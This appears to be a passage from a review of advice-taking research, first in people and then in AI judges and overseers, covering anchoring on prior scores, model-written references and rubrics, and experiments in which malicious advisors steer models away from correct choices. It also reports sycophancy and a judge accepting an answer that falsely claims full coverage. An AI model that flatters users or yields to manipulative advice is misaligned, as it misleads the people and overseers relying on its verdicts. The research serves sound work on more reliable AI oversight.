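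Another explanation is that people think they are better than their advisors. Confidence does affect how much advice people take. *Context of advice* describes experiments in which participants took more advice when the researchers blurred the photographs to be judged, and less when the researchers made participants feel powerful. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, attribute discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with little trust in the advice.

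Inflated confidence does not fully explain why people discount advice. Soll and Mannes (2011) asked participants how accurate they thought they and their advisors were. The participants overrated themselves, but they gave their own estimates more weight than even these beliefs justified. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the more accurate participants did not discount advice more than the others, in contrast to Yaniv's result.

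In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving and state their confidence. Each then saw the judgment and confidence of an artificial advisor and made a final decision. The researchers tailored most of the seven advisors to the participant, such as one that was 20 percent more accurate than the participant and one that matched the participant in accuracy and confidence. In the first experiment, participants learned about each advisor from feedback over 54 trials. In the second, the researchers also told them the advisor's characteristics and their own. People still gave their own judgment and confidence too much weight, and they fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached with the better advisors.

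The remaining explanation is that discounting protects people from careless or hostile advisors. Jaquiery makes this case in *Context of advice*. Suppose Sally asks a colleague, Hanan, whether to apply for a promotion. Hanan may want the job herself and discourage Sally. Even a well-meaning advisor may spend less effort on someone else's problem, or sound certain only because she always does. A person's own opinion carries none of these risks. People who have dealt with such advisors all their lives have good reason to give advice less weight by default, and may keep doing so in a laboratory where the advisors are harmless. Trouche and colleagues similarly propose that evolution favoured a default caution towards what others say.

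In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery tested whether people weigh advice differently when the advisor might deceive them. A computer generated advice about historical dates in the same way for two advisors. Participants read that one would give the best advice it could, and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". They rated each piece of advice for honesty before making their final estimate. Fifteen people rated at least some advice from each advisor as honest. The average weight they gave to the advice they rated honest was 0.67 when it came from the trusted advisor and 0.48 when it came from the suspect one. In a second experiment, the label applied to a whole group of advisors rather than an individual, and the average weights among 43 people were 0.55 and 0.44.

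People thus become more cautious when they have a reason to be, even about advice they believe. This does not show that caution causes ordinary discounting, and Jaquiery calls that idea speculation. It is also hard to refute. Zonca and colleagues used artificial advisors and avoided suggesting that these had intentions, but participants could still have brought the habit from everyday life. Jaquiery's computer simulations show that discounting can evolve where advice is sometimes deceptive, noisy or hard to interpret. This makes the account plausible but does not show that human discounting arose this way.

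The three accounts can all be partly right. Protection would explain why people discount advice, while overconfidence and one-sided access to reasons would explain how strongly they do so in a given case. An older idea, that people stay close to their first estimate because it acts as an anchor, has less support. Harvey and Harries (2004) found that discounting depended on which number was labeled "your estimate" rather than on which number the participant had given.

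### Giving weight to useless advice

Anchoring does help explain the opposite error, which is giving weight to useless advice. An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it even when it carries no information, and advice can act as one. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, ran four experiments in which they introduced some of the advice as useless. Participants still moved their estimates towards it, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for how much weight participants had meant to give it.

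Some of this advice was labeled as coming from a random number generator, and *Context of advice* reports that it influenced people about as much as advice from humans who weren't labeled as highly expert. Participants gave wildly implausible numbers less weight, but still some. Schultze's earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice", 2010), offers two reasons: people misjudge how informative the number is, and when they consider whether it might be right, they mainly recall knowledge that supports it.

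Expertise does not protect people from this. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals moved their sentences towards a sentencing demand when they knew it was random, and even when they had thrown the dice themselves.

The cost depends on how far away the useless number is. Suppose a person's first estimate makes the best use of what they know, and random numbers lie a typical distance D from it. Giving them a weight w then adds

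w²D²

to the expected squared error. If D is three times the person's own typical error, a weight of 0.1 raises the squared error by 9 percent, 0.2 raises it by 36 percent and 0.3 by 81 percent. A slight pull towards useless numbers does little harm, but the damage grows with the square of the weight.

One of Yaniv's experiments comes close to measuring this cost. He gave 76 students "advice" that a computer had generated by moving each student's first estimate 15 to 75 years earlier or later. Half of it pointed towards the truth and half away from it. The students, who thought it came from other people, gave it average weights between 0.23 and 0.38. Their average error barely changed, from 65.6 to 63.4 years, whereas real advice had reduced errors by about a fifth in his other experiments. Their estimates didn't get worse partly because they could tell some of the bad advice from the good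 and, on average, gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth.

Schultze and colleagues found that the strength of anchoring does not depend on the quality of the advice. Anchoring may therefore help when the advisor is good, because it offsets some of the egocentric discounting. When the advisor is bad, nothing offsets the anchoring, and the person would have done better not to see the advisor's number.

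People can also give bad advisors too much weight for emotional reasons. *Context of advice* describes an experiment by Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) in which participants gave less weight to advisors with a conflict of interest, but those the researchers had made anxious beforehand gave advisors about the same weight with or without one.

### Checking advice against one's own opinion

When people know nothing about an advisor, they can still judge the advice by how plausible it sounds. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports that people can distinguish very good from very bad advice without any information about its quality, probably because very bad advice is implausible.

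But what sounds plausible depends on what a person already believes. Yaniv had a computer pick real estimates by other people that were near to, at a medium distance from or far from each student's first answer. The 48 students gave them these weights:

| Student's knowledge | Near | Medium | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| above the median | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| below the median | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

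The more knowledgeable students distrusted advice that was far from their own estimates, and the less knowledgeable ones gave it about half the weight. Both responses make some sense. A large disagreement suggests that the advisor is wrong if the student knows the subject, but a student who doesn't may well be the one who is wrong and have a lot to learn from the advice. The advice cut the less knowledgeable students' errors by 27 percent and the more knowledgeable students' errors by only 6 percent.

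In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people give the most weight to advice that is moderately far from their first estimate. They give less weight to very near or very far advice, largely because they more often keep their first estimate in those cases. Near advice still makes them much more confident in their answer. Other researchers have found that the weight keeps rising with distance, so the pattern seems to depend on the task.

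Trust changes how people interpret disagreement. In Jaquiery's experiments, when advice was far from participants' own estimates, they often still believed and followed it if it came from the trusted advisor. When it came from the suspect advisor, they were more likely to label it deceptive and keep their estimate. The advice was equally accurate in both cases, and in the first experiment its average error was less than half that of the participants' first estimates.

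### Labels and track records

People can give identical advice different weight depending on its stated source or whether they paid for it. *Context of advice* reviews an experiment in which people gave the same advice more weight when its source was labelled an "expert" rather than a "novice". In another, people gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to identical advice they got free, although a coin toss had decided whether they had to pay. Önkal and colleagues (2009) found that people gave identical stock forecasts less weight when the forecasts were attributed to a statistical model instead of a human expert, though other researchers have since found people who prefer advice from algorithms.

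A track record is better evidence than a label, but people need to see and remember it. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants gave more weight to better advisors even without feedback, and the difference grew when they learned the right answers. In later experiments on stock prices, Önkal and colleagues (2017) found that labels had a strong effect, while experience of the advisor's accuracy had no clear effect on its own, though experience did matter in their follow-up experiments.

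Bad advice damages a reputation more than good advice improves it. According to Bailey and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute this to people fearing the harm from bad advice more than they value the benefit of good advice. An average advisor sometimes gives bad advice, and so ends up with nearly the same reputation as a poor one. Bailey and colleagues see the same asymmetry in their own figures. Advisors described neutrally earned only five points more than those described as bad, while those described as experts earned 11 points more than those described neutrally, so an advisor without a reputation starts out close to the bottom.

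In the 2025 experiments by Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, people who received advice made better first estimates on later questions of the same type, especially if the advice was good. The weight of advice doesn't measure this effect. In one experiment, students estimated distances between European capitals, and advice about one pair of cities could correct a general tendency to guess too high or too low. This complicates judge-advisor experiments, because earlier advice may have influenced a person's "independent" first estimate.

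### Several advisors

If several advisors and the person they advise are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair of them are equally correlated, each opinion deserves the same weight. Two advisors together should then get two thirds of the total weight, and eight advisors should get eight ninths.

People don't give advice more weight when it comes from more advisors. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave participants two, four or eight opinions at a time. According to *Context of advice*, participants discounted the advice just as much when they received more opinions. Minson and Mueller (2012) found that people gave a pair's joint estimate almost the same weight as an individual's. Jaquiery considers this harder to defend than ordinary discounting. Suspicion might justify favouring one's own view over one stranger's, but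 it is much less clear why one's own view should keep the same weight against the views of ten strangers.

The evidence is not entirely consistent, however. Earlier research found that people follow the combined advice of several advisors more than the advice of one. In *Why Do We Follow Multiple Advisors' Advice More Than One Advisor's?*, Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt suspect that this is partly because the combined number is more precise. An average of three estimates tends to be a number like 1,347, which may look more expert than a round 1,300.

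Someone who looks for agreement among advisors may also pick a less accurate panel. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) point out in *Investigating judges' advice selection and advice weighting* that advisors who share errors agree more with each other and are usually less accurate.

### Confidence and calibration

People give confident advisors more weight. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and it works as long as advisors are more confident when they are right. But some advisors are much better calibrated than others, so a person has to learn how often a particular advisor is right at a given level of confidence.

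People seem to find it difficult to use an advisor's confidence to weigh its advice. Zonca and colleagues included one advisor whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy and another whose confidence was unrelated to it. Participants adapted to the advisors' general characteristics but did not consistently apply what they knew to individual decisions, even when the researchers had described each advisor to them. Jaquiery ran two experiments to test whether people trust an advisor more once they are familiar with how that advisor expresses confidence. Neither supported the idea, though he suspects the design was at fault.

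A visible mistake has a clearer effect on credibility. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses who had made an error in their testimony. The error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than when they had been unsure. The less confident witness could even seem more credible after the error. A witness who was unsure about the detail they got wrong has shown some awareness of what they don't know, which is a reason to believe the rest of their testimony.

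Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found a similar effect for advisors in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*. When participants could see how accurate the advisors had been, confidence helped the accurate ones, but participants gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident and inaccurate. When this information was missing or cost money, confident advisors were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an advisor was, the less interested participants were in paying to see the advisor's record.

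## How AI judges react to another model's verdict

People tend to give advice too little weight, but language models err in both directions. A model tends to keep its earlier answer when it can see it, but otherwise it usually switches after a single opposing verdict, even from a less reliable advisor. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, though in experiments with malicious advisors, leading models of 2026 also switched easily.

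### An experiment with an invented advisor

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues adapted the judge-advisor experiment to language models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It answered 2,000 two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. It then received each question again, along with another model's answer and that model's accuracy, and gave a final answer.

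The other model did not exist. Because the researchers had invented it, they could vary three things independently:

- The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.
- The stated accuracy ranged from 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 100 percent.
- The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or put "xx" in its place.

The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They rescaled these probabilities to match how often the model was right.

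When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model switched answers 85 percent of the time if it couldn't see its first answer and 39 percent of the time if it could. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its final confidence in its first answer and the confidence Bayes' rule would give.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| blank | 0 | +21 |
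| agrees | +5 | +9 |
| contradicts | −30 | +9 |

With its first answer hidden and no advice, the model was almost perfectly calibrated. Seeing its own answer made it 21 points overconfident, although this gave it no new information. Opposing advice made it 30 points underconfident. When the model saw both, the two errors largely cancelled, and its final confidence was 9 points off.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared each change in confidence with the correct change under Bayes' rule. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as far. With the first answer shown, opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have, after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing that answer.

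### How contradiction overturns a sound verdict

In the earlier example, an advisor with 70 percent accuracy rejected work that the overseer was 80 percent confident was sound. The overseer's confidence should have fallen by 17 points, to 63 percent. If it instead falls 2.58 times as far, it drops by 43 points to 37 percent, and the overseer rejects the work. An overseer that did this in every such disagreement would always copy the advisor's verdict, and its accuracy on these cases would fall from 80 to 70 percent.

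Overreacting to supporting advice does much less damage. If the advisor had agreed, an update 1.1 times the correct size would have raised the overseer's confidence to 91 percent instead of 90.

The factor of 2.58 is an average, so single updates can be larger or smaller. The model's switching is more direct evidence. An overseer should give up an answer only if the advisor's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, but Gemma gave up answers it was much surer of:

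| Stated accuracy of the advisor | Confidence above which the model should keep its answer | Confidence at which it switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model often abandoned answers that had a 70 percent chance of being right, even when the advisor was no better than chance. Switching dropped sharply just above the confidence levels in the last column. When the advisor's stated accuracy was above 70 percent, the model switched nearly every time.

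The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. It described the advisor's answer as having "a 70% chance of being correct". A model that relied on this figure alone, instead of combining it with its own confidence, would put the chance that its own answer was right at 30 percent, however confident it had been before. Gemma did not rely on the figure entirely, since it often kept its most confident answers. The prompt also stated that the advisor had learned from the same data. This makes shared mistakes more likely, so the model should have given the advice less weight.

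GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too. The researchers could not measure this for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. DeepSeek 7B, a small model, did the task about as well as the others but did not follow the advice. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a related result by Qu et al. (2026), who found models easier to mislead than to correct. Agreement among other models led to more harmful changes when their answer was wrong than helpful changes when it was right.

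Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, a tendency researchers call sycophancy when a model agrees with whatever its user seems to believe. But a model that was only deferential would also overreact to supporting advice, and would not hold on to its own answer when shown that answer.

An overseer trained never to give in to bad advice might ignore good advice too. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

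### Attachment to its own answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the 39 percent came from the model simply copying the answer it saw. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and showed it the wrong answer as its own. The model changed that answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when they showed it its real answer, so it was still reading the question.

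In another test, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed the answer about as often as when the answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the same dependence on ownership in six open models, which were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence more accurate. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a study of 19 models, also found that models may favour their earlier choices when evaluating options. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence a model reports depends more on its commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

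People also favour whatever they believe to be their own answer, as Trouche and colleagues found, but they react to advice differently from Gemma, which moved much too far in response to it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, again found that most people move in the recommended direction but keep considerable weight on their first judgment.

The arrangement of the prompt determines which error an AI overseer is more likely to make. An overseer that reads the advice before giving a verdict has no earlier answer to stick to, so it is in much the same position as Gemma with its answer hidden. If it gives a verdict first and then reads the advice in the same conversation, it will be harder to sway, whether the advice is right or wrong.

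### Earlier scores and labels

An AI judge can receive a verdict that nobody meant as advice. If a model revises a text until a judge accepts it, for example, the judge's prompt may still contain the previous draft's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such a score acts as an anchor.

The experiment used 20 texts of decent quality: summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored each text many times from 0 to 5, where a score of at least 4 meant acceptance. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, it was also told that the text was a revision and given the attempt number and a "prior score". That score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. A third condition mentioned the revision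 but gave no score. The three conditions produced 185,271 valid evaluations.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw the random score:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 |
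| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, and its higher acceptance rate may be due to chance. The effect was weakest for code reviews, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

A judge can reasonably take an earlier score into account. The judges didn't know that the earlier scores were random, and a real score of 1.5 for the previous draft would be some evidence about the new one. But a developer who asks for a second score usually wants an independent one, and the judges' scores were influenced by the earlier ones.

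The exact prior score sometimes hardly mattered. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 93 percent to almost zero, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to an earlier judge's dissatisfaction. On one of the summaries, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points. Prior scores that averaged about 2.5 and carried no information lowered that summary's average score from 4.25 to 3.82, which amounts to giving them a weight of 0.24.

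Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the same summary. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Telling it to disregard prior scores left the drop at 0.46. With this instruction, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but including one still lowered GPT-4.1's score.

They then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 items from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11.3 percent when the label was in the prompt, so including the label cut corrections by 48 percent.

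The researchers put a wrong label in the prompt for the 219 items that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76 to 68 percent, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 (10 percent) of the 167 items it had judged correctly without the label. The warning did help on these items, as GPT-4.1 was then right 74 percent of the time whether or not it saw a wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help. A remedy that works for one task can therefore fail on another, even with the same model, so it is safer to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt if the judge doesn't need them.

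### Reference answers written by a model

A reference answer should influence a judge more than an earlier score, because the judge's task is to compare other answers with it. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 1,200 answers to questions about business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. Five models then judged the answers with various references. The researchers measured the models' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

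The results depended on whether the judge could answer the question itself. GPT-4o had the following agreement with the experts when it picked the correct one of two answers:

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| written by GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| written by an expert | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Writing its own reference answer made GPT-4o better at judging answers to questions it could answer correctly, but worse on questions it couldn't, where it most needed help. When GPT-4o gets a question wrong, its reference contains the same mistake, and it then grades other answers against that reference.

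References from a model can still work well if they are correct. The researchers took questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly according to the experts, and gave its answers to all five judges as references. They also had people edit the expert references so that they looked similar but were wrong. This time the judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect:

| Reference answer | Judge could answer the question | Judge could not |
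|---|---|---|
| none | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| correct, written by an expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

With a wrong reference, judges that knew the answer did no better than judges that didn't. Their false-alarm rate rose because they rejected correct answers that differed from the reference. Occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference*, described earlier, found that judges relied too much on their own beliefs. Its judges were supposed to follow the wrong reference, so every departure from it counted as an error, whereas Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the truth. The two results are consistent because judges that follow a wrong reference only part of the time do badly by both standards.

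The table also shows roughly how accurate an advisor's references have to be. A judge that can answer the question gains 0.10 from a correct model-written reference and loses 0.34 from a wrong one. If these gains and losses average out, which is only approximately true of kappa, references help this judge only if more than about 77 percent of them are correct. A judge that can't answer the question gains 0.30 from a correct reference and has almost nothing to lose from a wrong one.

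Reference answers can be wrong if no one checks them. MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, includes 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for questions on mathematics and reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. Current models would make fewer mistakes on these questions than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but developers also ask them to write references for much harder questions.

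### Accuracy, track records and labels

Gemma switched more often when the advisor's stated accuracy was higher, and models can also respond to a track record. In *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), ChatGPT-4 combined two forecasts into one over many rounds, and each time it saw how far off each source had been in the previous round. It gave less weight to sources that had just made large errors. The researchers also labelled some sources as human and some as a machine-learning model. The human label lowered the weight by only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the machine label made no significant difference.

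Feng and colleagues conclude that the model punishes human errors more severely than machine errors. Their figures give little support for this, because in the regression that separates the two, the weight the model gives a source falls with that source's past error at almost the same rate for both. They also asked the model to rate its trust in each source. When both sources made large errors, labeling a source as human lowered the weight the model gave it but had no significant effect on its trust rating. A developer who wants to know how much an AI judge relies on an advisor should therefore measure that reliance rather than ask the judge.

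A human label can also have the opposite effect if it mentions expertise. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes/no questions together with the unanimous answer of up to nine friends, experts or other language models. They made these answers right half the time at random, so none of the groups deserved any weight. The table gives the share of wrong answers when all nine advisors were wrong:

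| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| reasoning in several steps | 39% | 16% |
| moral judgment | 64% | 39% |

Without advice, the judges got 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions wrong, so advice from nine other language models misled them only slightly. Advice from friends had about as much influence as advice from language models. When an expert and a language model disagreed and the judge changed its answer, it moved towards the expert's answer 81 to 95 percent of the time.

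Other models had only a weak influence here, whereas Gemma switched readily. The questions may explain some of the difference, since the model could find the answers to the reading questions in a passage, while Gemma had to recall latitudes. Gemma was also given an accuracy figure for its advisor. A language model that presents its verdict as an expert's could gain unwarranted influence.

Labels mattered less in an older experiment. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) tested Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon on multiple-choice questions. Another model's answer strongly influenced all three, but describing its source as more authoritative or more confident increased the influence only a little. The influence was weaker when the models had been highly confident in their own answer. Both the models and the prompts differ between the older and newer experiments,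 so it isn't clear that newer models are more sensitive to labels.

### Advisors with bad intentions

An advisor can also mislead on purpose. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 can tell a helpful advisor from a malicious one. Each model had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer among online listings that included a scam, and pick which of four code changes fixed a security hole. The last task is closest to an overseer's work.

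The advisor was GPT-5, which had the right solution. The researchers instructed it either to help the models being tested or to steer them away from the best choice. Those models were told only that the suggestions came from an external advisor. Without advice, they succeeded 67 to 74 percent of the time. Helpful advice raised the average success rate by 20 points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Malicious advice lowered success by 26 points on the code task, 50 on the websites and 46 on the listings. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most vulnerable model on average, with a loss of 48 points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash was the least vulnerable, with a loss of 28.

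A model's success without advice did not correlate significantly with its success under malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. These figures are imprecise because there were only 4 website tasks and 10 of each other kind. The advisor also wrote persuasive messages, so the losses reflect the effect of its arguments as well as its verdicts.

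The models could often recognise bad advice when asked about it. In a separate test, Robinson and colleagues had them rate the suggested action from −1 (works completely against the task) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but tend to trust it without doing so.

They tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the instructions saying that the advice might be manipulative and that the model should follow it only if it believed it was correct. The other was a "vigilance harness", a program that separates the decision into several queries. One query extracts the action that the advisor recommends. A second rates this action, and a third chooses an action independently, both without seeing the advisor's message. The harness updates its trust in the advisor after each rating,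 and follows the advice only if this trust exceeds an estimate of the model's own success rate. The table shows the change in success compared with having no advisor, in percentage points:

| Protection | Malicious advisor | Helpful advisor |
|---|---|---|
| none | −41 | +20 |
| warning | −23 | +4 |
| vigilance harness | −4 | +3 |

The harness prevented nearly all of the harm but also most of the benefit, so the models did about as well as they would have without an advisor. The warning removed almost as much of the benefit as the harness did but prevented less than half of the harm. On the code task, the warning made almost no difference against the malicious advisor.

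The harness's formulas explain why it rejects so much good advice. Trust starts at 0.5, and after one positive rating v it rises to 0.5 + v²/4. If the model succeeds 70 percent of the time on its own, trust has to exceed 0.7 before the harness accepts advice, which takes a rating of about 0.9. In single-decision tasks, helpful suggestions received an average rating of 0.54. A rating of 0.54 would raise trust only to 0.57, so the harness would ignore the advice.

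## Evaluation criteria written by a model

A rubric leaves the verdict to the overseer, but a poor one can still mislead it. On difficult pairs of answers, rubrics written by people make AI judges much more accurate. Rubrics the judges write themselves help a little, make no difference or do harm, depending on the study. A self-written rubric is advice from the overseer's own model, so it is likely to have the overseer's blind spots.

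### How a rubric leads to a verdict

To generate a rubric, a developer gives a model the task and asks for criteria. The model may see only the task, or some sample answers as well. The judge then checks each answer against each criterion. Some judges look over the completed checklist and give an overall verdict, while others add up the results. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, write the sum as

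score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

where each g is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. The judge prefers the answer with the higher score.

A criterion that both answers meet adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect the comparison. Suppose two functions average non-empty lists correctly, but one crashes on an empty list. Both pass "Does it return 5 for the list 2, 4, 9?", so the rubric needs a question like "Does it handle an empty list?" to separate them. Without that question, the comparison ends in a tie, or something less important decides it, such as whether the code has comments.

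Evaluation with model-written criteria can fail because the criteria are flawed or because the judge misapplies them. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives one example in which a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked and another in which a vague criterion lets an incorrect answer pass. A judge with good criteria may still notice that a function crashes and choose it anyway. Researchers can separate the two failures by having the same judge use rubrics from different writers.

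### Human and self-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, selected from existing datasets that recorded which answer people preferred. In some pairs, the instruction had several requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse answer looked better because it was much longer, better formatted or more confident. In still others, AI judges made repeated errors when reasoning about the pair. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a rubric of 2 to 10 items.

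Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The table gives the share of pairs on which it agreed with the recorded preference:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
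| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of the seven judges scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which is possible because many of the pairs are misleading by design. Rubrics the judges wrote themselves improved all seven scores, but five of them by less than five points. Replacing these with human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The judges and the procedure stayed the same, so this difference comes from the criteria.

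The difference was largest for safety. With one method of writing rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash judged 25.3 percent of the safety pairs correctly using its own criteria and 91.3 percent using criteria written by humans, which stated when the answer should be a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The method that recovered the most, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. A criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't list it, so Zhang and colleagues are too harsh in calling the unmatched criteria hallucinations. But if a rubric has 15 items and only four match what people consider essential, the other 11 can easily outweigh them.

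Extra computation did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57 percent. Asking the models to revise their rubrics changed accuracy by about a point at most. Rubrics sampled from the same model probably share the same omissions, much as a judge repeats its mistakes on a second run. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4 percent with two criteria drawn from the human rubric to 85.3 percent with eight.

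A more recent experiment suggests that models can generate the right criteria but have trouble choosing among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for four legal review tasks, each with an existing expert rubric of 58 to 73 items. The model searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contracts clause by clause or following one company across files. The resulting pool covered 87.6 percent of the expert criteria. But when a program picked 60 criteria from the pool without seeing the expert rubric, they covered only 34.9 percent. When the selection used the expert rubric, 60 criteria were enough to cover the full 87.6 percent.

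The program ranked each criterion by its similarity to others in the pool, so it favoured criteria the model had repeated and passed over important ones that appeared only once. Adding a new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5. These figures come from only four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself decided which criteria matched.

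### An impossible request

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it "to handle all the cases". No realistic program can do that, because the two systems are too different.

Answer A gives a partial converter that uses simple text patterns, but claims it handles every case. Answer B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and gives code for a defined subset of queries.

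The human rubric requires an answer to

- acknowledge that handling all cases is unrealistic,
- state which queries it supports and which it excludes, and
- implement the conversion for the supported queries.

By these criteria, B is better. The model's rubric instead requires a particular parsing library and programming pattern, neither of which the user requested. It also treats "all the cases" as a requirement. Under this rubric, the judge accepts A despite its false claim because it passes the implementation checks, and rejects B, the honest answer, because it is incomplete.

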